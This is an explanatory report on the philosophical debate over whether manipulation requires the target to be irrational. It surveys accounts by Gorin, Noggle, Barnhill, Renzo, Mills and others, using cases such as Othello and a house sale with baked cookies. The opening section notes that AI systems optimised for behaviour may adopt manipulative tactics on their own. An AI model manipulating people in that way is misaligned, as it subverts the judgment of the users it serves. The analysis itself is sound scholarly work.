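# Does manipulation require the target to be irrational? The debate and its consequences for AI persuasion

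## What manipulation, non-rational influence and irrationality mean

Manipulation is a way of getting other people to believe, feel or do what one wants without forcing them or simply giving them good reasons. Common examples are guilt trips, flattery, nagging and peer pressure. Philosophers began publishing on the concept only in the 1970s (Cohen 2025, *An Elusive Concept*), and they still disagree about what, if anything, the examples have in common.

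A couple selling their house bake cookies just before the open house because they know the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. They don't lie about the house. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, thinks the couple manipulate their visitors, but that a bakery worker who sets fresh cookies in an open window to draw people in off the street does not manipulate anyone. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in a remark that Cohen quotes, finds it "not clear" that staging a house for sale is manipulation.

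One possible explanation of Barnhill's pair of verdicts is that the smell of cookies is a fair reason to walk into a bakery but no reason to pay more for a house. A visitor who makes an offer partly because of the smell has made a mistake, however small, and the sellers were counting on it. Many philosophers generalise this into the irrationality requirement, the claim that manipulation always exploits or produces irrationality in its target. Their opponents describe people who were manipulated even though they reasoned perfectly well. Who is right depends a good deal on what "irrationality" means.

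AI has made this question practical. Laboratories and lawmakers often define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning, and if a system can manipulate people who reason well, a test based on that definition will miss the manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a further complication: a system built to increase some behaviour may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative in a human being, although nobody chose them.

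### Between persuasion and coercion

The influencer is the person or system that tries to change the mind or conduct of another person, the target. Rational persuasion means influencing the target by giving them reasons, evidence or arguments to assess. Coercion means, roughly, influencing the target with threats they cannot resist.

Bioethicists long defined manipulation as any influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, traces this definition to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who sorted influence into these three categories in 1986. She objects that the definition is too broad, because it counts a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture as a manipulator, along with anyone who says something flattering to cheer up a partner after a bad day.

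Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out a second difficulty with defining manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Such a definition depends on understanding persuasion and coercion, and in their view philosophers understand neither very well as a type of influence. A more serious problem for this report is that the definition rules out any overlap between manipulation and rational persuasion, which is in dispute. If manipulators sometimes work by giving their targets good arguments, the two do overlap, and drawing the line between them more carefully won't fix the definition.

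Non-rational influence works other than by giving reasons. Examples include a smile, background music, a frightening picture and the order of items on a menu. This definition doesn't imply that the target becomes irrational. Cohen distinguishes non-rational influence, which bypasses the target's reasoning, from irrational influence, which engages that reasoning in a way that subverts its standards. He also shows that ordinary speech contains non-rational influence. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a jeer, often depending on the delivery, which is not an argument that anyone could assess. If every such ingredient counted as manipulation, all speech would be manipulative.

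### Three versions of the requirement

Philosophers usually state the irrationality requirement by saying that manipulation "bypasses or subverts" the target's reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, regards this as the dominant view, if there is one, and rejects it. An influence bypasses reason if it doesn't engage the target's rational capacities, and subverts reason if it engages them in a way that makes them work badly. Subversion can happen in two quite different ways, so the phrase contains three claims.

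On one view, the manipulator bypasses the target's reason altogether. Gorin borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean, unhappy with an easygoing academic called Beth, hires psychologists who brainwash her into becoming a tireless scholar. Beth's judgement plays no part in the change. But everyday manipulation rarely works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten ordinary tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, and notes that none of them completely bypasses the target's capacity to deliberate. A guilt trip, for example, requires a target who can work out what she is supposed to feel guilty about.

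In another version, the manipulator exploits a flaw the target already has. In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a scarce and expensive treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, when he could have said just as truthfully that 90 per cent do. She decides against it. The doctor exploited her existing susceptibility to framing effects, which are changes in choice caused by describing the same facts differently.

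In the remaining version, the manipulator creates a new flaw in the target. Gorin imagines officials who use a compliant press to frighten the public, then introduce a bill that promises security and tightens their own hold on power. The fear leads citizens to give safety more weight than it deserves. Philosophers in this debate call such a flaw a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard for its kind. Examples are false beliefs and guilt out of proportion to the offence.

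The line between exploiting irrationality and producing it is not sharp. In another of Gorin's examples, someone triggers a friend's half-buried compulsion to check the stove, so the friend turns back and misses a play. The compulsion already existed, but the overpowering urge to go home was new. The cookie example is also hard to classify. The smell may lift the visitors' mood without their noticing, which would be bypassing. It may exploit a standing human tendency to let a good mood affect a judgement about something else. Or it may give the false impression that this is a happy house. Someone who believes in the requirement should be able to say which of these the sellers are doing, because different evidence would bear on each.

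### Coherent and badly wrong

"Irrational" has at least two meanings. One is structural irrationality, a conflict among a person's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. These attitudes conflict whatever the person's grades or finances are. The other meaning is a failure to respond to reasons, that is, to believe, feel and act as the reasons that really exist support. Judging whether medical school is a sensible plan for this person is a question about responding to reasons, and it does require knowing about their grades and finances.

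One person's beliefs can be more coherent than another's and still be further from reality. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) describes two brothers, Tom and Tim, who each believe that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried several times to fly and now believes that he cannot, so his beliefs contradict one another. Tim concludes that he can fly, which makes his beliefs more coherent than Tom's but less accurate. An influencer who led Tim to this conclusion by pointing out what his other beliefs implied would have left him with consistent beliefs and at risk of jumping from a window.

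A person's reasons can depend on the facts, on their evidence or on what they believe. In another of Fogal and Worsnip's cases, a barman serves you petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. The facts give you a strong reason not to drink it, but your evidence gives you a reason to drink. If the glass were in a mechanic's garage and reeked of petrol, and you still believed it was gin, only your belief would favour drinking it. Fogal and Worsnip argue that if rationality concerns reasons at all, it most plausibly concerns those that a person's evidence supports. On that account, the customer in the bar is not irrational. Some philosophers go further and use "rationality" only for coherence, though that is a minority position among those who study belief.

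What the irrationality requirement amounts to depends on which sense of "irrational" is meant. In one of Gorin's examples, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists fills his speeches with Scripture to win over religious conservatives. He plausibly manipulates the voters he wins this way. Suppose that they want a president who shares their faith, have heard him quote the Bible for months and have seen no sign that he is pretending. He has not bypassed their reasoning, since his plan depends on their drawing the obvious inference. Their attitudes do not conflict, and they have followed their evidence. But they have not responded to the reasons that really exist, because they took his faith as a reason to vote for him and he does not share it. The case therefore refutes the requirement if it is about structural irrationality, but fits it if it is about responsiveness to reasons in the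 full sense.

A defender can therefore fairly move from the narrow reading to the wide one. But on the wide reading, everyone who has ever fallen for a good lie was irrational, which is not what most people mean by the word. The requirement is then more about whether the target gets things right than about how well the target thinks. Gorin believes that even the wide reading fails, citing cases in which the influencer offers only good reasons.

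### Two claims that people run together

The irrationality requirement is the claim that manipulation requires the target to be irrational. This differs from the claim that all non-rational influence involves irrationality. The two are easy to confuse because of a bad argument: manipulation is not rational persuasion, so it must be non-rational influence, so it must make people irrational. The first inference assumes that no one can manipulate by giving reasons, and the second treats "non-rational" and "irrational" as synonyms.

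A counterexample to the claim that manipulation requires an irrational target must involve someone who was manipulated, but not through a flaw in their reasoning. The target may still hold some silly beliefs, as everyone does, provided the influence did not work through them. Defenders of the claim can respond by denying that the case is manipulation or by identifying a flaw that the influencer used, and much of the literature consists of these two responses.

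The claim about non-rational influence has a different kind of counterexample, in which something other than a reason moves a person without making them less rational. The influence need not be manipulative. For example, a smoker may have known the statistics for years but become afraid only when he sees a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet. He learns nothing new from the photograph, but if his fear is now in proportion to the danger, it is hard to say what is irrational about his response.

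Cases like the smoker's don't refute the irrationality requirement. Its defenders can agree that plenty of non-rational influence is harmless and say that this is why it isn't manipulation. Barnhill credits Noggle with this position and calls manipulation and non-rational influence "orthogonal". On this view, influence is manipulative if the influencer intends to leave the target's beliefs, desires and emotions in worse order, and arguments and pictures can each be used for that or for the opposite. Innocent examples of non-rational influence, such as smiling or dressing well for an interview, therefore refute only a crude version of the bypassing view, on which bypassing reason is enough for manipulation.

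One easy counterexample to the requirement that the target be irrational should be set aside. Suppose your partner wants a family camping trip and you don't. In the middle of the discussion, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping. They cheer, and you give in. Barnhill calls this manipulation, yet your reasoning is sound, since the children's disappointment is a real reason to go. But your partner changed your situation, not your judgement, and Barnhill sets such cases aside as the manipulation of situations. Most defenders of the requirement would want the same exemption. That is fair, although the border is vague. A friend who threatens to sulk unless you agree has also changed your situation, but emotional blackmail is a standard example of ordinary, psychological manipulation.

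A single sound counterexample would show that manipulation does not always work through a failure of reason, and so does not do so by definition. It might still work that way in the great majority of cases. Cohen, who attacks nearly every definition on offer, warns against making too much of such counterexamples, since we should expect any account of a social phenomenon to be somewhat vague.

### Manipulative and wrong

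Whether an act is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Greenspan recalls the scene in which Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence, pretends to be so enthusiastic about the job that his friends pay to do it for him. One can call that manipulation without much wanting to condemn it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Few people would say that he acted wrongly on balance. Many would still say that it would have been better to find another way, which implies that what he did was pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh it. Gorin describes a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient choose what she wants on reflection. He holds that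 the doctor manipulates her and that this is not even pro tanto wrong.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes a disagreement about whether the term should be morally neutral. Some theorists think any account of manipulation must explain its bad reputation, while others want to define the term purely descriptively and ask separately whether manipulation is wrong. The second approach has a practical advantage, because if "manipulative" already means "wrong", then calling an advertisement wrong because it is manipulative doesn't explain why it is wrong.

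Gorin suspects that part of the irrationality requirement's appeal comes from a moral argument that people seldom spell out: manipulation is bad and rational persuasion is good, so no act can be both, so manipulation must always interfere with the target's reason. Without the moral premise, the conclusion needs separate support. Moral judgments can also confuse disputes over particular cases. Someone who says the doctor can't have manipulated her depressed patient, because she did nothing wrong, has judged her ethics but has not addressed how she influenced the patient's mind.

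## Why manipulation is thought to work through a failure of reason

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago is an officer who secretly hates his general, Othello. He convinces Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. He does this by dropping hints, asking leading questions and using a handkerchief of Desdemona's that turns up in Cassio's possession. Othello goes mad with jealousy and kills her. Philosophers who write about manipulation often turn to this play because hardly anyone would deny that Iago manipulates Othello. The play also makes it look obvious that manipulation requires the target to be irrational. By the last act, Othello believes something false, suspects two innocent people and is in a rage that the facts don't support. Iago caused all of this on purpose, and it is hard to say what the manipulation would have consisted of if he hadn't.

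Barnhill compares two closely matched stories about a father, Mike, and his daughter, Janice. In the first, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and Mike, who thinks she should save her money, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong and should return it. She feels guilty and gives it back. Barnhill calls only the Brazil story manipulation. Mike repeats himself, makes Janice feel guilty and gets his way in both stories, so those features can't explain the difference. A good explanation is that guilt is an appropriate response to embezzling money but not to taking a holiday.

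Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, likewise thinks that understanding manipulation requires knowing how people fall short of perfect rationality. In one of his cases, a property company encourages prospective tenants to look only at the monthly rent, even though electricity, water and upkeep will cost them a great deal. The company seems to be counting on the tenants to make a mistake.

Philosophers who think manipulation involves some failure in the target disagree about where that failure occurs. They also differ, often without saying so, over whether the target must be structurally irrational or need only fail to respond to reasons.

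### Influence that escapes examination

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which interferes with a person's options. Manipulation leaves those options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Iago's manipulation of Othello fits this description. Othello can still do everything he could do before, including asking Desdemona for an explanation, but Iago has corrupted the way Othello makes decisions.

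If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, then a job candidate who dresses smartly manipulates the interviewer. If only some do, the definition needs a way to pick them out, and most later accounts try to supply one. On either reading, Raz's definition does not require the target to be structurally irrational. A tenant who takes a flat because she finds the agent charming may believe that it is the best flat, want the best flat and sign the lease. Her attitudes are consistent with one another, and the problem is how she came to have them.

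Eric Cave gives a more exact account of one kind of manipulation. He separates concerns, which a person consciously favours, from motives that operate without her awareness. "Motive manipulation" is influence that works through these unconscious motives. The target's reason fails by playing no part, because she cannot weigh a motive she doesn't know she has. The account best explains hypnosis, conditioning and a subliminal "Drink Coke" message, at least as people imagine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes popular ideas of their power as wildly exaggerated. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

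Cave's cases probably don't involve irrationality in either sense. When a thirsty person with nothing against Coke follows the subliminal message, it influences her without engaging her reasoning, but her attitudes don't conflict and she has a decent reason to drink something.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The influencer deliberately exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions. The target does not notice the influence, and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They start from the fact that people are influenced all the time without feeling manipulated. People can usually notice an influence and allow for it, as a shopper discounts the enthusiasm of a salesman on commission. The target of a hidden influence cannot do this, so she reasons without correcting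 for it.

The account works best where the influence is small and impersonal. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement relies on a bias and operates outside their awareness. A nutrition label does not manipulate them, because it encourages them to slow down and think. Susser and colleagues were mainly concerned with online platforms, which can use data to find a person's weak points and reach her when she is most likely to give in.

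Yet hidden influence does not need an irrational target. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that one of their mothers is coming to visit. The partner cleans the house, which Susser and colleagues describe as a rational decision based on false beliefs. The partner's attitudes are consistent, and it is normally sensible to believe one's partner about such things. Susser and colleagues define manipulation partly as exploiting weaknesses, so they would have to count ordinary trust as a weakness for the example to fit.

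### Open tactics and hidden intentions

Much everyday manipulation, such as nagging, happens in plain view. Barnhill points out that Janice may know exactly what her father, Mike, is doing and still feel guilty and cancel her trip. If manipulation has to be hidden, Mike has not manipulated her.

Susser and colleagues accept something close to this conclusion. They suspect that a person who openly tempts or guilts someone is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. On their view, we can call such a person manipulative because he keeps trying to manipulate people, but strictly he succeeds only when his target is unaware of what he is doing. Once she knows about the influence, they argue, it becomes one more thing for her to take into account. This position is hard to hold about Janice. Mike used guilt to make her cancel, and she felt guilty and cancelled, so it seems odd to call his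 attempt a failure. Her knowledge gave her a chance to correct for the guilt but didn't guarantee that she would.

Another reply is that the influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) defends the related view that a manipulator tries to move someone away from what he takes her will to be, using methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. The link to reason is plausible, since someone who misjudges what an influencer is after may not think to resist. Iago passes for a loyal friend, and if Othello had known that Iago wanted to destroy him, he would have examined every hint.

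The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, when both know what the teenager wants. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are just as open about their aim. Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, which is a weaker condition than successfully hiding them. But it is not obvious that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger could deny what he wants.

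Defining manipulation by hidden intentions rather than hidden influence also weakens its connection to irrationality. Othello trusts Iago, a comrade whom everyone around him calls honest. Believing a trusted friend without suspicion is not usually a failure of reasoning, so a philosopher who defines manipulation by hidden intentions could drop the irrationality requirement and keep the definition.

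### Bad reasons and faulty attitudes

Claudia Mills's 1995 paper *Politics and Manipulation*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs and desires by knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The target's reason is fully engaged, but she gives a bad reason the weight of a good one. Othello, for example, takes Desdemona's handkerchief as proof of adultery, while Iago knows that it proves nothing.

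Mills's definition also fits one of Barnhill's political cases. A member of Congress gives a speech full of unfamiliar programmes and acronyms, then shows an alarming chart with a single red line pointing down and says the economy will tank if the bill passes. The confused audience takes the chart for the conclusion of an analysis. Audience members can accept that conclusion without contradicting themselves, so Mills's definition requires a failure to respond to good reasons but not structural irrationality.

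Not every manipulator offers a reason, however. Barnhill objects that sellers who bake cookies before an open house present no argument. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) repeats a story that students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. If this really was conditioning, Skinner acquired a desire to move without coming to believe that he had a reason to.

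Noggle therefore widens the account from bad reasons to bad attitudes. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers inside the target. Each kind has its own ideal setting, and a person acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from its ideal. Since few people have ideal attitudes to begin with, he adds that the influencer must be trying to make the target's attitudes worse than they already are.

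| Attitude | Ideal | Attempt to make the target fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | It is true | A swindler posing as a police officer asks a woman to withdraw her savings to help catch a dishonest bank teller |
| Attention | It goes to all and only the true beliefs that are relevant | Iago keeps Othello thinking about the handkerchief |
| Desire | It matches what the person believes she has most reason to do | Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread |
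| Emotion | It is appropriate to the situation | Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness is called for |
| Emotion, as a guide to attention | It makes things stand out as much as they matter | Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, so that her anxiety will let him bully her about whose family to visit |

Only the ideal for desire concerns structural irrationality. Someone who gives in to temptation most wants to do what she believes she has less reason to do, which philosophers call akrasia. The other ideals concern how an attitude fits the world. The swindler's victim can have consistent beliefs about the police, the teller and her savings, and Peter can be angry with Mary without contradicting himself. Noggle's account covers both kinds of failure without requiring a particular one. This breadth is its main strength, because it lets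 the account treat lying, tempting and conditioning as the same sort of act.

It also separates manipulation from conduct that looks similar. A psychologist might use conditioning, as Skinner's students did, to help a patient want what the patient already believes she has reason to want. Noggle calls this therapy because it moves the patient's desire towards its ideal.

In 2025 Noggle published a revised theory, the Mistake Account, which he summarises in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. It defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake, either the adoption of a faulty mental state, as in deception, or an akratic choice, which goes against the target's own better judgment. Noggle includes akrasia to explain manipulative pressure, though critics doubt that pressure always works that way. A target who chooses akratically is structurally irrational, but one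 who adopts a false belief may be coherent. Noggle also suggests that the whole account could be restated in terms of tracking reasons, so that both kinds of mistake would count as failures to respond to reasons.

### Barnhill's amendment about self-interest

Barnhill thinks Noggle's 1996 account is almost right but too broad. She compares two fictional stories in which President George W. Bush is unsure whether to approve torture, illegal wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq. In one, Vice President Dick Cheney flatters him as the kind of man who makes tough decisions that others are too timid to make. Bush, who is insecure and needs to see himself as a tough guy, approves the policies. In the other, his adviser Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves the policies for that reason. Barnhill thinks Cheney manipulates Bush but Rove does not.

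Bush falls short of an ideal in both stories, since a president should not approve torture to win an election. But Rove appeals to his self-interest, and making someone act too selfishly is not necessarily manipulating him. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short of ideals in a way that is typically against her interests, or likely to be in the circumstances. The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits the target. In another of her cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though it helped him, presumably because letting flirtation settle a medical question is usually unwise.

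Whether Noggle needs the amendment depends on what Rove believes about re-election, which the story leaves out. Noggle judges an influence by the influencer's own ideals for the target. If Rove sincerely thinks that re-election is a good reason to approve the policies, he is not trying to lead Bush astray, and Noggle can already agree that Rove isn't manipulating him. The two accounts disagree only if Rove knows that Bush ought to give re-election less weight, and in that case Barnhill's verdict is less clearly right. Her addition does not bring in structural irrationality either, since a man who chooses what seems tough because he admires toughness is being consistent.

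### Deliberation turned against the person deliberating

In Jason Hanna's view, manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Showing a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung is a non-rational means, but it doesn't worsen deliberation, so it is not manipulation. Framing effects and misplaced guilt fit the definition. The handkerchief is harder to fit, because Othello treats it as evidence and draws an inference from it, which looks like reasoning. Hanna would have to call planted evidence a non-rational means or leave such cases to another account. Like Raz, he requires worse deliberation but not conflicting attitudes.

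Massimo Renzo's account is designed to cover manipulation by planted evidence. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), he imagines that Al, who dislikes Clint, gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb among innocent people. Al knows there is no such plan. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint.

Renzo explains what Al has done by distinguishing a person's actual reasons from her apparent ones, which are the reasons she seems to have given how things look to her. Al gives Bianca apparent reasons to believe that Clint is dangerous, and these give her an apparent reason to kill him when her actual reasons forbid it. Al intends this mismatch. He needs Bianca to deliberate, because the harder she tries to do what she ought to do, the more likely she is to do wrong. If he had drugged her or hit her on the head, he would also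 have stopped her from acting on her actual reasons, but he would not have manipulated her.

A manipulator can also get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. In Renzo's example, someone persuades a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy purely on the grounds that it will impress the boss. The colleague has good reasons to support the policy, but she doesn't act on them.

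Of these philosophers, Renzo shows most clearly how little irrationality manipulation may need. He compares Bianca with a woman who has equally strong evidence against Clint because of an optical illusion, and with one whose informant is honestly mistaken. Following an argument by Sarah Buss, he grants that Bianca is as capable of exercising her own agency when Al deceives her as she would be if an illusion misled her. She has weighed her evidence properly and her attitudes are in order. Her case differs because someone set out to mislead her. Renzo therefore supports the irrationality requirement only on its wide reading, which counts Bianca as irrational for getting the facts wrong.

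*Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (Renzo, 2025) builds a moral argument on this idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Renzo argues that the manipulator takes over the target's practical agency, meaning her capacity to decide and act for reasons, and turns it against itself, thereby using it as a mere means to his own ends. Renzo applies this even to a manipulator who acts for the target's own good. He may want her to achieve one of her goals, but he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

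Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong because of its effect on deliberation. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. Renzo criticises her position in *Manipulation and Practical Agency*. If Gibert is right, there is one less moral reason to accept the irrationality requirement, though manipulation might still always impair deliberation.

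Renzo's 2021 paper covers only some of what people call manipulation. It sets aside the use of human shields, which gives an enemy a new and genuine reason not to shoot, and the brainwashing of child soldiers, which implants new values. Renzo doubts that these cases and Al's trick are all the same kind of thing.

### Variations on Othello

All these philosophers can agree that Iago manipulates Othello in Shakespeare's version, though Hanna needs a broad idea of non-rational means to do so. They would explain it differently. For Susser and colleagues, the important fact is that Othello cannot see what Iago is doing. Mills would point to the handkerchief, Noggle to Othello's false belief and jealousy, and Renzo to how Othello's own search for the truth leads him to the wrong answer. Changing the story brings out their disagreements.

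Suppose Othello notices Iago stoking his jealousy and becomes jealous anyway. Susser and colleagues would have to say that Iago tried to manipulate him but did not strictly succeed. Noggle says explicitly that a person can be quite aware of someone playing on his emotions while the manipulation works. For Noggle, it matters only that Iago is trying to produce jealousy that Iago knows to be groundless.

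Renzo varies the case to show that a mistake by the target is not enough for manipulation. Suppose a maid accidentally leaves the handkerchief in Cassio's room, and Othello draws the same conclusion. He is as wrong as before, but nobody has manipulated him. The target's irrationality is therefore at most a necessary condition for manipulation, and every account also needs a condition about the influencer.

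Suppose instead that Iago's evidence is so good that any careful person would believe it. This puts Othello in Bianca's position. Mills, Noggle and Renzo would still say that Iago manipulates him, because Iago has disguised a bad reason, produced a false belief and made Othello's apparent reasons differ from his actual ones. None of their accounts requires Othello to reason badly from what he has seen.

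The original play obscures this because Othello also does something that Iago's evidence cannot excuse. He might reasonably believe a skilful deception, but Renzo observes that even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello would not have been justified in trying to kill her. Noggle treats these as two separate manipulations, one of Othello's beliefs and another that plays on his anger. The second looks much more like what most people mean by irrationality. Someone who takes *Othello* as proof that manipulation requires an irrational target may be thinking only of his rage and overlooking the misleading evidence of the handkerchief.

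### Whose standard counts

Anyone who holds that manipulation makes people fall short of a standard has to say whose standard it is. Suppose that Iago sincerely but wrongly believed Desdemona to be unfaithful, and used the same hints to warn Othello. Othello would end up with a false belief, though Iago did not mean to mislead him. Now suppose that Iago believed her innocent, as in the play, but she was in fact having an affair with Cassio. Iago would then give Othello a true belief while trying to give him a false one.

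Noggle would say that Iago acts manipulatively only in the second version, because Noggle judges the act by what the influencer takes to be ideal for the target. He argues partly by analogy with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and repeating an error in good faith isn't lying. Deceptive manipulation should work the same way. Otherwise someone could tell a devious lie without manipulating anyone, just because the lie happened to be accurate. Noggle also argues that a rule against manipulation makes sense only if people can tell when they are breaking it. People know what they believe, even though they may not know what is true, relevant or appropriate.

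Noggle accepts that, on his view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not acting manipulatively, because the racist thinks the fears are justified. He says that we can condemn the racist for his racism instead, and that he may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share those beliefs. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion and believes in the product. Noggle replies that such an advertiser, if any exist, is not a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely believes the earth is flat is not lying when he says so.

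Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which influence is manipulative when the influencer introduces an attitude or reason that really is faulty. This gives a more natural result in the case of the racist, because his audience ends up with unwarranted fears whatever he believes. But the standard is hard to state because, as Noggle notes, reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and there may be no objective answer. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the matter. Her draft definition mentions the manipulator's ideals, but the version she published in 2014, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not specify whose ideals it means.

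Noggle also considers and rejects judging attitudes by the target's own standard. Using that standard would bring manipulation closest to structural irrationality, since the target would end up with attitudes she herself regards as defective. It would also have the strange result that someone who thinks pity is always a weakness would count as falling short whenever a friend moved her to pity, even when the situation called for it.

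If the influencer's standard counts, manipulation need not make the target's thinking any worse. For example, Iago can aim at a false belief and accidentally produce a true one. Noggle's 1996 paper defines what it is to act manipulatively and does not address what it is to be manipulated. It therefore supports the weaker claim that manipulators aim at a failure of reason, rather than the claim that their targets suffer one. Even the weaker claim is open to doubt, because Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators do not usually aim to violate norms of belief or emotion, and that the violation is a side effect of getting what they want.

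The influencer's standard is also difficult for other people to apply. Noggle says that to find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that manipulation is a better subject for private conscience than for punishment. The standard is even harder to apply when the influencer may have no such thoughts. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases where algorithms select what people see online.

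An objective standard can be applied without knowing what the influencer thinks, but an outside observer then has to decide which beliefs, emotions and choices are faulty. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller do something like this in *Phishing for Phools*, which describes a range of sales practices as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a criticism by Sarah Skwire, who accuses them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. On her reading, Akerlof and Shiller infer that these consumers must have been manipulated because the two economists would have chosen differently.

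## People who are manipulated while reasoning well

If Iago's evidence had been good enough to fool any careful person, Othello could have reasoned well and still been manipulated. Gorin goes further and argues that a manipulator can use only good reasons and sound arguments, so the target need not make any mistake.

He reaches this conclusion by elimination. His opponents hold that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, by which he means the abilities to revise one's beliefs by ordinary logic, to judge options by one's own beliefs and values, to take in new information, and to act on one's considered judgement. He considers different meanings of "bypass or subvert" in turn. For each one, he describes a manipulator who doesn't meet the condition, and a defender can respond by adopting a wider meaning.

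| What manipulation must do to the target's rational capacities | Case against it |
|---|---|
| Leave them out of the process altogether | Election |
| Create a state of mind in which they cannot work properly | A doctor who frames a risk |
| Stop them from serving the target's own ends, given what she already believes and values | Lucrative Suicide |
| Stop them from guiding her to what the reasons really support, whether or not she knows of those reasons | Trust Me, Global Warming |

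The third row is close to structural irrationality, since it concerns only whether the target acts in line with her existing attitudes. The fourth concerns responsiveness to reasons. Anyone who accepts that version can dismiss the first three cases, so Gorin's conclusion depends mostly on Trust Me and Global Warming.

In Election, Jones, a religious sceptic running for office, quotes Scripture to religious conservatives. He does not bypass their rational capacities, because he needs the voters to infer that he shares their faith. Gorin expects his opponents to concede this but object that the voters would probably have acted differently had they known more. That objection is fair, and it shifts the debate to a later row of the table. The doctor's case is a counterexample to the second row, because he relies on a bias that his patient already has and so doesn't need to put her into any new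 state of mind.

### Jacques and his cousin

In Lucrative Suicide, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would have no meaning without God. He would find a meaningless life little more than suffering and boredom, and would see no reason to continue it. But he believes in God, so he carries on. His cousin James, who will inherit a large sum when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending to lead him to suicide. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

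James does not frighten or confuse Jacques, or exploit a bias. The conclusion follows from what Jacques already believed. Gorin infers that manipulation can leave a person's rational capacities free to serve that person's own ends. Cohen agrees. He thinks James's ulterior motive is what makes this manipulation, and that similar cases are easy to invent.

Comparing James with an innocent speaker supports Cohen's diagnosis. If Jacques had heard the same arguments from a lecturer who had never met him, he would have reasoned the same way and died the same way, but nobody would have manipulated him. The quality of his reasoning can't explain why one case is manipulation and the other isn't. A defender of the irrationality requirement can still say that some flaw in Jacques was necessary for the manipulation, though not sufficient.

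Gorin admits that Jacques's reason may have failed him. Perhaps he should not have believed that a godless life is meaningless, or that suicide is the right response to meaninglessness, or should not have let abstract metaphysics move him to something so drastic. On Mills's definition, a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin therefore suggests widening it to include manipulators who, like James, exploit a target who already mistakes a bad reason for a good one. On the fourth version, then, James did take advantage of a failure of reason.

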